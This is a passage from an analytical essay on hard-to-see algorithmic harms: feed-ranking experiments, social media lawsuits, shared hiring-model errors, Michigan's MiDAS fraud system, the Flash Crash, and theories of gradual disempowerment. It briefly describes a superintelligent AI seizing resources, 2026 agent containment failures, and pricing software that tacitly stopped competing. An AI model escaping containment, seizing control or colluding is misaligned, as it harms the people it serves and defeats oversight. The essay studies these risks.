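Stray and colleagues' polarization result barely passed the 5% significance threshold, and they had named ten main outcomes in advance. If there were no real effects, testing ten outcomes would produce about one false positive in every two such studies. All five rankings moved polarization in the same direction, which is reassuring, but only two had a significant effect individually. The news ranking did not improve people's knowledge of the news.

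### What short trials miss

Philine Widmer, one of Gauthier's co-authors, told PsyPost (*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*) that the effects were small by conventional standards but appeared after only seven weeks, while people have used such feeds for years. That is a fair point, but we can't multiply the seven-week effect over years of use. An extra 0.12 SD every seven weeks would add up to an absurd total of almost 9 SD in ten years. The effect must level off or fade, and we can't tell from the experiment when.

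Stray and colleagues think that users adjust to a new ranking within about three months, and that a six-month trial therefore captures most of the change. This may be true of habits such as time spent on a platform, but party identity could change far more slowly, as the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests.

Trials on individuals also miss effects that reach everybody. Suppose, with invented numbers, that politicians write angrier posts because anger ranks well, and that this makes the whole country 5 points more hostile, through television and conversation as well as feeds. Seeing those posts ranked first adds another half point. Both groups in a trial would already be 5 points more hostile, so the trial would measure only the half point. Iyer and Schroeder make much the same argument, that engagement ranking may do most of its damage by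 rewarding politicians and publishers for divisive content. They add that average effects can hide larger ones among vulnerable users.

Researchers can trace this feedback further with a model than with a trial. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) presents a model in which rewarding engagement within a personalized ranking gradually makes audiences more polarized, and a controlled experiment supported the model's predictions. How well the result applies to a platform with millions of users depends on whether people there behave as the model assumes.

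None of this gives critics grounds to assume a large hidden effect. Iyer and Schroeder mention an internal Facebook study, larger than the academic ones, that found no effect of big ranking changes on well-being. Its researchers concluded that general surveys were the wrong instrument and recommended asking about specific bad experiences. They may have been right, since a bullying message is easier to remember than a slight drop in contentment, but changing the measure after every null result would prevent researchers from discovering that their hypothesis is wrong.

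### How feeds drew attention without a transcript

Recommender systems drew public attention without producing quotable outputs, so attention does not depend on such outputs. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed thousands of pages of the company's internal research, which became known as the Facebook Papers. Newspapers could quote those pages, though they couldn't quote the effect of a feed. The documents also showed that Facebook had run its own experiments on ranking, so critics no longer had to rely on users' impressions.

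The European Union adopted its Digital Services Act in October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT's release. The law requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services, including recommender systems, pose to society, and to offer users at least one feed that isn't based on profiling them. The experiments raise doubts about the feed requirement, since switching the algorithm off made no measurable difference to most X users' politics, and a chronological feed on Facebook contained more untrustworthy content. The law's rules on risk assessment and researchers' access to data may be more useful.

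In the United States, feeds got front-page coverage mostly because of court cases. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in the case of a young woman known as Kaley, who had used social media compulsively as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million each in compensatory and punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026).

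Most of the later cases ended in settlements. In August, Meta settled with nearly every US state and territory several days into a federal trial. The Associated Press valued the settlement at $17 billion in *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), while later reports put it at up to $18 billion. About $5 billion of that depends on the states reaching similar deals with Snap, TikTok and YouTube, according to bdnews24's *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026). Meta also agreed to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. Another Los Angeles case, brought by two teenagers, ended when Meta settled at the end of October and Snap settled on 2 November, two days before opening statements were due. Morris wrote in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million* that about 9,800 personal injury cases were still pending.

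Some of the year's largest penalties had little to do with ranking. A New Mexico judge's $25 billion order against Meta concerned data privacy and its handling of hate speech, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Including it in a total for "algorithm cases" would exaggerate how much attention was given to feeds.

The court cases gave reporters an identifiable young plaintiff, company documents and famous executives on the witness stand. The features blamed in the cases, such as autoplay and infinite scroll, are also visible to anyone with a phone. A case about one person's childhood is easier to follow than a 2-point average, and Tabi Ward's experiment on AI risk stories suggests that individual victims raise concern a little more than statistics do. However, The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta*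 (2026) noted that settling before trial spares executives from testifying and keeps insider documents out of public view.

A verdict also doesn't measure an effect. The jury had to judge what the companies did to Kaley, but nobody could show jurors what her childhood would have been like without Instagram and YouTube. Meta responded that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". In Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), one juror said of the companies, "We wanted them to feel it". Punitive damages are partly meant to do that, but the size of an award is little evidence of how many other children the platforms harmed.

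The lawsuits and the experiments also concern different harms. The plaintiffs blamed the platforms for depression, anxiety and eating disorders in young people, while the researchers recruited adults and mostly measured their politics. So the billions of dollars in settlements neither contradict the null results on polarization nor show that the public has noticed the effects the researchers were looking for.

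### Whether attention fell once chatbots arrived

Public and scientific interest in feeds continued after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Science* and *Nature* published the first papers from the 2020 election project eight months later. An experiment by independent researchers in the summer of 2024 had 1,256 participants, and another that began that autumn had 9,386. The first jury verdict came in 2026.

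This doesn't rule out diversion, because lawsuits and academic papers appear years after the concerns that prompted them. Families were suing over social media before most people had heard of ChatGPT, and courts don't drop cases when news coverage moves to another topic. If researchers switched from feeds to chatbots in 2023, the gap in the literature would appear only around 2026 or later. Detecting diversion would require counting new grants, new projects and news stories about recommender systems before and after ChatGPT, and comparing them with those for a technology topic that chatbots didn't affect. Allaham and colleagues' news data can't be used for this because their search terms left out recommender systems.

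Chatbot technology has helped this research in one respect. Piccardi and colleagues credit recent language models with making it possible to judge posts by content as a feed loads. One of Stray and colleagues' rankings used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick out posts that challenge political stereotypes. Researchers can now use browser extensions to test a new ranking without a platform's permission, but the extensions work only on desktop computers, and most people read their feeds on phones.

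## Failures shared by many automated decisions

Researchers can measure a feed's effect by comparing groups of users, but to find an error shared by many automated decisions, they have to follow the same person from one decision to the next. Hardly anyone has the records to do that. The danger of shared errors is greatest under algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones.

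### Ten employers and one applicant

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of the qualified people who apply. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified applicant is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model, and it gives each of them the same answer about a given applicant, the chance is one in five.

An auditor who examines any one of these employers finds a 20% error rate whether the employers share a model or make independent errors, and averaging all ten audits doesn't distinguish the two cases. If a million qualified people apply to all ten employers, the employers make two million wrongful rejections either way. If the errors are independent, probably nobody is rejected by all ten, whereas the shared model causes all ten to reject the same 200,000 people and none of the other 800,000. To detect the difference,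 someone would have to match applicants' names across the records of ten companies that may be competitors. An applicant rejected by all ten sees only her own rejections, which look like bad luck.

This can happen even if the employers buy different products. Suppose that 5% of qualified applicants have something in their history, such as a long gap between jobs, that every employer's software marks down. Each employer independently rejects about 16% of the other qualified applicants, which keeps its total rejection rate at about 20%. About 5% of qualified applicants are then rejected by every employer, roughly 500,000 times as many as if the errors were fully independent. Even a small overlap therefore affects how many people are rejected everywhere far more than each employer's own error rate does.

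### Why a better algorithm can lead to worse hires

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves with a simple model that employers can lose from monoculture too. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value, the same for both firms, but the firms see only imperfect rankings. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use a vendor's algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it would give both firms the same ranking, while their own rankings are independent of each other. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person still available, and candidates accept any offer.

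The proof needs two further assumptions:

- When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is, on average, better than its second choice.
- A firm does better when its competitor uses a less accurate ranking, because the competitor is then less likely to take the best person.

Under these assumptions, however good the firms' own judgement is, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will choose regardless of what the other does. Yet both firms would hire better people if neither used it. The table gives invented figures for the average quality of the person a firm hires.

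| | Competitor uses its own judgement | Competitor uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own judgement | 70 | 66 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 73 | 68 |

Switching to the algorithm gains a firm 3 points if its competitor hasn't switched and 2 points if it has. Both firms therefore switch and end up with 68 instead of 70.

The loss falls on whichever firm hires last. If both use the algorithm, that firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If it had made its own ranking, it would sometimes have disagreed about who was best and could then have hired its own favourite. For two equally accurate rankings, the advantage of independence is:

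advantage = chance that the rankings disagree about the best candidate × average gap between first and second choice when they do

With a 40% chance of disagreement and a gap of 5 points, the firm that hires last gains an average of 2 points from independence. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a hiring committee with two posts to fill. Under their assumptions, the committee should fill one post, then draw up a new ranking the next day for the other.

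The theorem proves that such an algorithm exists, but real hiring software may not be like it. A sufficiently accurate algorithm would produce better hires even if every firm used it. The two firms in the model always hire two people between them, so the harm is to the quality of the hires rather than the number.

### People whom every system rejects

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, looked at the applicants' side. They gave the name "outcome homogenization" to the situation in which the same people get bad results from every decision-maker they deal with, and proposed a way to measure it:

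homogenization = share of people whom every system fails ÷ share expected if the systems failed independently

A value of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce. In the ten-employer example, the value for the shared model is 0.2 ÷ 0.2^10, or about two million.

The researchers then tested whether models that learn from the same data fail the same people. Using US census records, they trained three models to predict whether someone had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line and whether they had health insurance. They trained the models once on the same people's records and once on a separate sample for each model. They ran a similar test on German credit records. Models with shared data generally failed the same people more often. Their error rates were almost identical to those of the models with separate data, so an ordinary accuracy test couldn't have revealed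 the difference. In the census tests, the overlap was clear for individuals but close to the level expected by chance for racial groups, which suggests that a standard bias audit could miss it too.

Sharing a large pre-trained model had mixed effects. In tests on photographs, the failures of models trained from scratch overlapped more than those of models adapted from a shared one. Knowing which parts systems share is therefore not enough to tell how much their errors overlap.

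Four years later, some of the same researchers obtained data on real applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. An applicant plays the games once, and pymetrics reuses the results for up to 330 days, so one poor performance can affect many applications. The company's software did not recommend about 42% of applications, which employers were then unlikely to consider.

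Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If the decisions were independent, the average rejection rate of 42% would predict about 3%. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them (about 21 people) got no recommendation, when chance would predict almost nobody. My figures for chance ignore differences between positions, but the researchers accounted for these and still found clearly more people rejected everywhere than chance would explain.

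The researchers compared this with an earlier experiment, which had sent 83,000 applications from fictitious people to 108 large US firms. In that experiment, the number of applicants whom every firm rejected matched what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that dependence on a single vendor may explain the difference. However, the earlier experiment used résumés designed to be equally appealing, so there was little reason for every firm to reject any one of them. Real applicants differ, and some apply for jobs that don't suit them. The pymetrics data include no measure of applicants' quality, so some of the 21 people may have been poor candidates for all ten jobs.

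The researchers also simulated running 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models, and even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52. But applicants would have to apply to 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent. On this evidence, employers' use of the same vendor lengthens some people's search for work but doesn't shut them out completely.

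The same data contain a racial disparity that was hidden when positions were pooled. Under US guidelines, selecting one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group can prompt scrutiny. Researchers at pymetrics had combined applications from all positions and found no gap that large. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, the selection rate for Black applicants fell below the threshold in 10.6% of positions. An auditor would therefore need to examine individual positions to find this disparity, and to follow applicants across employers to find those whom everyone rejects. Bommasani and colleagues could do both because pymetrics gave them the data voluntarily and could not veto their findings. They worry that publishing the results will discourage other vendors from giving researchers similar access.

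### How often language models make the same mistakes

Employers increasingly use large language models to read applications, and these models make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice tests to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Test | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
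|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when different companies had built them. If that pattern continues, better models will make fewer mistakes but share more of them. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because a good exam question has one tempting wrong answer, and people who get it wrong tend to choose that one too. The study has no human comparison, so we can't tell whether errors by employers' software overlap more than their recruiters' errors would.

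Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. That is far below the 75% who would be left out if a single model ranked everyone for the same job, but far above the 0.3% (0.75^20) expected if the firms' decisions were independent. Some of the excluded résumés may also have been a poor fit for the job.

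*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared two versions of ten language models. The base versions had only learned to predict text, and the post-trained versions had been trained further to follow instructions. Each model repeatedly chose between two invented job candidates. A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked them less than half the time. The base models excluded 5.6% of candidates and the post-trained models excluded 17.3%, compared with about 1% if each model's result were an independent coin toss.

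Most of the increase probably came from the post-trained models agreeing about who was better qualified. One candidate in each pair has to lose, and it isn't an error if nearly every model prefers the stronger one. The treatment of age is better evidence of a shared error, because the researchers varied graduation dates while keeping qualifications the same. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of the older candidates and 14.5% of the younger ones. Post-training moved eight of the ten models against older candidates.

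Human prejudice varies more from one employer to another. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues cited a study in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant could often find a fairer employer. That would be harder if most models shared a bias. But Bone and colleagues tested short, artificial profiles on models small enough to run on one graphics chip, and a real employer might use a larger model or keep a recruiter involved.

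### Whether the overlap does any harm

Manish Raghavan, who helped prove the 2021 theorem, later criticised the most common complaint about monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how employers rank people. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without a job whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. A firm whose first choice takes another job moves down its list, so someone the shared algorithm ranks fortieth still gets hired.

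This is a serious objection to the ten-employer calculation, which counts rejections, not unemployed people. If the employers had vacancies to fill, they would have to go back to some of the applicants they had turned down. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that one algorithm is more likely than many to shut out a whole social group. Sharing one would guarantee that a group lost out if every available algorithm had an extreme bias against some group. If none had such a bias, sharing one would guarantee that no group lost out, while using many might still leave a group jobless by accident. They add that discrimination may be easier to find in a single ranking than in the combined effects of dozens.

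They take the loss of information more seriously, because several different algorithms can together detect things that one would miss. An employer could recover much of this information by combining the algorithms into one, if that were practical.

Sharing a model had some benefits in simulations by Kim and colleagues, in which 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs. When every firm used the same model, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find work under a shared model, but about seven times as likely when firms' preferences were random. A shared model therefore gives less advantage to people with time to send more applications. But it also produced the worst hires of all the language-model arrangements. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic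 Monoculture* (2026) calculates how much a hiring market can lose when firms act selfishly on shared advice, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in markets of that kind. It doesn't settle whether the same is true under other models of monoculture.

The argument about a fixed number of jobs applies only where rejecting one person creates an opportunity for another. It doesn't apply when a government agency wrongly accuses someone of fraud, because the accusation doesn't clear anyone else.

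### Michigan's fraud accusations

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud by people claiming benefits. The software compared claims with employers' records and sent questionnaires to people whose details didn't match. If they failed to reply in time, the software could find them guilty of fraud without staff looking at the case. The state then demanded the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

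Claimants' lawyers objected that the system spread earnings evenly over each 13-week quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in five weeks and then lost her job would appear to have earned $500 every week, including the eight weeks when she was honestly claiming benefits. Anyone with a similar work history would be falsely accused in the same way.

The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made alone and found that 93% were wrong. Including cases in which staff had played some part, the state had falsely accused about 40,000 people. Each received a letter about their own claim, with nothing to suggest that thousands of others had the same problem. Lawyers who represented many unemployed people were better placed to notice the pattern. They helped bring a federal lawsuit in April 2015, local reporters covered the problem, and the agency stopped letting the software decide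 cases alone later that year. The 93% figure became public in December 2016, just over three years after the system started, and made national news. In 2022, Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a separate case.

As with the Arkansas care algorithm, Michigan did not examine the accusations properly until a lawsuit forced it to. Attention to chatbots can't explain the delay, because MiDAS had stopped deciding cases alone before Microsoft released its chatbot Tay. Even with no chatbot scandal competing for attention, it was hard to see that the accusations formed a pattern.

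### When systems react to each other

Automated systems can also fail together without sharing a model, if each responds to what the others do. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) puts the temporary loss at nearly a trillion dollars.

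US financial regulators published their explanation almost five months later. An investment fund had used an automated program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts, which are bets on the future level of the market. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which increased the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. If reselling doubled the number of contracts traded in a minute from 10,000 to 20,000, the program would try to sell 1,800 instead of 900, even though no new long-term buyers had arrived. Prices in the futures market stopped falling after an automatic five-second pause in trading.

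The crash was news within minutes, but the interaction behind it became public only because regulators could reconstruct the trades from detailed records. Their account may be incomplete. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the same futures market, including on the day of the crash.

German petrol stations are a much less visible example. Pricing software became widely available to them around 2017. The economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as a station starting to adjust its prices far more often. They found that profit margins rose after stations apparently adopted the software, but only at stations with competitors nearby. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it, and the increase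 took about a year to appear.

If the software simply helped stations set prices more efficiently, a station with no local rivals should have benefited too. The pattern suggests instead that the programs had learned not to undercut each other, though nobody had instructed them to cooperate. The evidence is indirect because the economists inferred which stations used the software and couldn't inspect how it worked.

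A driver would have had little chance of noticing that the pricing programs had stopped competing, because German fuel prices change several times a day and a small rise looks the same whether it comes from the oil market or from the software. The economists could detect this because German law requires stations to report every price change to the competition authority. They released their findings in 2020, about three years after the software spread. Fernández Ashman and colleagues cite both the fuel prices and the Flash Crash in criticising draft European rules on reporting AI incidents, because the rules are written as if one system causes one event.

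## Theories of gradual structural harm

The economists who studied German petrol stations could look for a specific sign of harm, a rise in profit margins. There may be no such sign of structural risk, because every system could work as intended and people could still end up with less say over their work, their culture and their government.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) credits Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe with separating structural risks from accidents, in which a system malfunctions, and misuse, in which someone uses it to do harm. The paper also describes a rare case of a slow shift of power becoming visible. In February 2021, the Australian government proposed a law that would make Facebook and Google pay for the news they distributed. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw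 its search engine, before the two sides reached an agreement. Australians had come to rely on both companies over many years, and the dispute gave newspapers an event to report.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

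1. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without human work and thinking.
3. As AI replaces that work and thinking, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
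5. The systems affect one another, so when one drifts away from human interests it pulls the others with it.
6. People could therefore permanently lose the ability to influence their own future, which would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody intended it.

Theories of gradual structural harm rest mainly on the claim that institutions serve people because they depend on them. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them reasonably content. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and software did most of the clerical and military work, the government would have less reason to care what citizens wanted. People might keep the vote, but officials would lose little by ignoring them between elections.

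Oil states are a partial precedent, since a government funded by oil needs less from its citizens, and many such governments are autocratic. But Norway has remained highly democratic, perhaps because its democratic institutions are older than its oil industry. If so, strong institutions might survive after a government stops needing its citizens, even though that need helped create them. Kulveit and colleagues' argument holds only if this protection eventually fails.

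The economy and culture could drift in similar ways. Workers whom employers no longer need have less money to spend, so companies have less reason to make what those workers want. Ideas used to spread only if people found them worth repeating, but AI systems could produce and pass on material that does its audience no good. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one part of society could correct another for long. A government could tax AI companies and support displaced workers, but the same companies could influence the government, and AI-written media could shape what voters ask for.

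*Gradual disempowerment*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that this could happen even if developers prevent AI systems from seeking power or scheming against people. In that case, an investigator would find no rogue agent in the logs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar path, in which each decision to hand something over to a machine is reasonable but together the decisions weaken the institutions through which people could object. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of regaining it. Observing society at a single point in time could show that people have little influence, but not that they will never recover it.

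### Decisive and accumulative risk

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, also describes harm that builds slowly, but her scenario ends in a disaster that everyone would notice. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI might cause human extinction or irreversible decline. The decisive hypothesis is that the cause would be an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent machine taking control of the world's resources to pursue a badly chosen goal. The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions would gradually weaken society until a triggering event brought it down.

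Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, surveillance has spread, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments busy with their own crises can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

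In this scenario the newspapers would be full of the blackout, and an incident database would list a cyberattack. Neither would record why a society that could once have restored the power and calmed the streets was no longer able to. Whether damage accumulates in this way depends on how well society repairs itself between shocks, which a simple formula makes clear:

resilience = 100 − number of shocks × (damage per shock − repair before the next)

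In an invented example, a society starts with 100 points of resilience, loses 3 in each shock and repairs 2 before the next. After 40 shocks it has 60 points, too few to survive a blackout that requires more than 65. If it repaired all 3 points each time, it would still have 100, and the same blackout would be serious but survivable. Kasirzadeh argues that AI would both add to the damage and reduce the capacity for repair, but she gives no estimate of either.

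Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread but much weaker evidence that they are irreversible, since trade and daily life largely recovered. The second objection is that nobody could track so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring, with early warnings when society approaches a critical threshold. However, she does not say where the thresholds lie or what the warning signals would be, so for now the hypothesis gives monitors little to watch for.

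### Slow violence

In a 2011 book on environmental damage, the literary scholar Rob Nixon called gradual, mostly unseen harm "slow violence". He described it, as quoted in *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2022), as "a violence of delayed destruction that is dispersed across time and space". A village whose groundwater slowly becomes toxic may suffer more than one hit by an explosion, but there is no single event for journalists to cover.

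*Environmental Slow AI* (2026) reads Nixon's idea of slow violence as being more about perception than speed. Slow violence escapes notice because it doesn't fit the stories through which people usually recognise harm. Generative AI separates cause from consequence, since a prompt typed in one country leads to electricity use and waste that are spread over other places and later generations. The paper suggests drawing people's attention to these effects when they decide whether to use the system.

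Teo (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and its ‘slow violence’ to human rights*, applies the idea to law. She argues that AI gradually weakens the foundations of human rights as well as violating particular rights. For instance, people can't claim a right against a decision they don't understand, so a system meant to empower individuals against powerful institutions stops working for them. A job applicant who doesn't know that a hiring tool rejected her is in roughly this position.

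Nixon's idea explains well why such harm might be overlooked, but the explanation applies with or without chatbots. People neglected river pollution long before chatbots produced shocking transcripts, such as the one in which Sydney declared its love for a journalist. If slow harms are hard to see anyway, we would expect people to neglect them even without such transcripts, so the neglect alone is not evidence that chatbots diverted concern. Scientists can measure the poison in a river and the electricity that AI consumes, but a weakened foundation of human rights is much harder to detect.

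*Gradual Disempowerment* and the work on slow violence both treat inattention as a reason the harm continues. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) goes further and identifies attention to salient events as the main cause. It describes a future in which AI systems allocate public resources according to what is most noticeable. Careful human deliberation then looks slow and expensive, so institutions hand more decisions to machines. People lose the skill to make those decisions, and then the ability to contest them.

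This is the most direct theoretical link between salience and structural risk, but its conclusion depends on every step, and the early steps are doubtful. Outrage can also bring people back into a process, as it may have done with Michigan's fraud accusations. The theory describes a world in which machines already do most intellectual work, so present-day coverage of chatbots can do little to confirm it.

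### Whether people would push back

Jedlička's main criticism of *Gradual Disempowerment* and Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that people in them do surprisingly little to save themselves. He argues that both accounts extrapolate current trends as though society merely reacted to technology. They describe feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as protest movements, political conflict and countries that choose a different course.

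He also argues that people respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to what it does. If enough customers believe that a financially sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Predictions about AI could also help cause what they predict, or help prevent it. A widely believed warning that workers will lose their power might lead them to organise while they still have some, which would make the warning false.

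Jedlička slightly overstates the case against Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries and describes citizens resisting surveillance, though in her account the resistance leads to more surveillance. But he is right that neither work gives a reason to think the damaging feedback would be stronger than the corrective kind. Kulveit and colleagues do argue that people might well notice the harm and still be unable to do much about it, because the usual forms of protest work only if the protesters are needed. A strike, for example, would put little pressure on an employer who could replace the strikers with software.

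That answer is strongest late in the process, when AI can already do nearly everything. It is less convincing for earlier years, when workers and voters still have leverage. The US social media cases suggest that institutions can respond to harm without a single dramatic event, since Meta agreed to pay billions of dollars and change its products for teenagers. But those cases took years, and the plaintiffs could describe an injury. People could not easily sue over a small loss of political influence, such as a vote that matters 5% less than it did two generations ago.

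Jedlička still thinks major social conflict over AI is possible, and suggests that some of the most serious disruption could come from people's expectations of very advanced systems as well as from the systems themselves. He uses historical comparisons mainly to illustrate what might happen, so his mechanisms are also unproven. They show that gradual disempowerment isn't the default outcome of current trends, but not how likely it is.

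### AI as normal technology

Another reply is that AI will change society slowly enough for people to keep control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) use the title phrase to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They object to treating AI as a separate species that will become superintelligent and largely autonomous.

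Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on the difference between inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them. A laboratory can release a better model in an afternoon, but a hospital that wants to use it has to test it, train staff, change its procedures and decide who is liable for mistakes. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around steam engines. If AI spreads at a similar pace, people will have time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many jobs to shift towards supervising AI.

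*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the LessWrong forum, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but calls it a non sequitur to conclude that they will stay continuous with those of earlier inventions. The criticism is fair, and slow adoption is even less of an answer to Kulveit and colleagues, whose theory doesn't require a sudden jump. Their theory fits a world in which each hospital takes five years to adopt AI and then never goes back. Slow adoption does, however, allow time for the corrective feedback that Jedlička describes.

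The agent break-ins of 2026 also seem to weaken the claim that people can stay in control without drastic measures. But those were failures of containment, which companies could investigate and try to fix. They are weak evidence about whether citizens are losing influence over their governments.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, structural harms such as inequality, concentration of power, damage to the press and democratic decline matter more than the sudden catastrophes that dominate debate about AI safety. Their priorities are therefore closer to those of Kulveit and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest, and they disagree mainly over whether ordinary policy can reverse the damage. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as job displacement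 and misinformation. Politicians therefore can't fairly cite "normal technology" as a reason to leave those harms alone.

### What could stand in for a transcript

A theory that predicts invisible harm risks fitting any evidence, because people can read incidents as signs that society is weakening and a lack of incidents as a sign that the harm is hidden. None of the theories is evidence that structural harm is under way, and neither is the absence of complaints. To make the theories testable, someone has to say in advance which measurements would count for and against them. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking several, including how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. The table lists three measures and the results that would bear on gradual disempowerment.

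| What to measure | Result that would fit | Result that would count against |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | Falls most in industries that adopt AI fastest, and workers' political influence falls too | Holds steady as AI spreads, or falls without any loss of influence |
| Share of decisions that nobody effectively reviews | Rises year after year, including for appeals | Stays level or falls as organisations use more AI |
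| Skill of trained staff working without AI | Declines and doesn't return with practice | Holds up, or returns quickly |

Labour's share of income is the part of what an economy produces that goes to workers as pay and benefits. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8% for businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. The share was above 60% for most of the second half of the twentieth century, and much of the fall came in the 2000s, long before ChatGPT. Economists have blamed it partly on foreign competition and the growth of very large companies. A falling share also doesn't mean falling pay. If an economy grows from 100 to 200 while labour's share drops from 60% to 50%, workers' income rises from 60 to 100. The figure can be evidence that workers are becoming less central to production, as the theory predicts, but not that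 AI is the reason or that governments have stopped listening to them.

Counting the cases that a person signs off would be a misleading way to measure how many decisions go unreviewed, because a tired official can approve 300 recommendations in a morning. A better measure would multiply the share of decisions that a person looks at by the share of deliberately planted errors that the person catches. A hypothetical agency that reviews 90% of its decisions but catches only 20% of planted errors would have an effective review rate of 18%. In Michigan, staff had played a part in some of the cases that produced false fraud accusations, so requiring human involvement doesn't guarantee a real check.

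Chatbot conversations can supply some evidence of gradual harm. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it might distort users' view of reality, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations but became more common over time. Users rated the worrying conversations more favourably than others, which suggests why they might not report them. According to the study, deferring to an AI isn't harmful in itself, and the analysis measured potential harm from transcripts without following users afterwards. The study treats the gradual disempowerment of society as a more permanent and pervasive problem, to which these conversations might contribute if people carried the same habits into their work.

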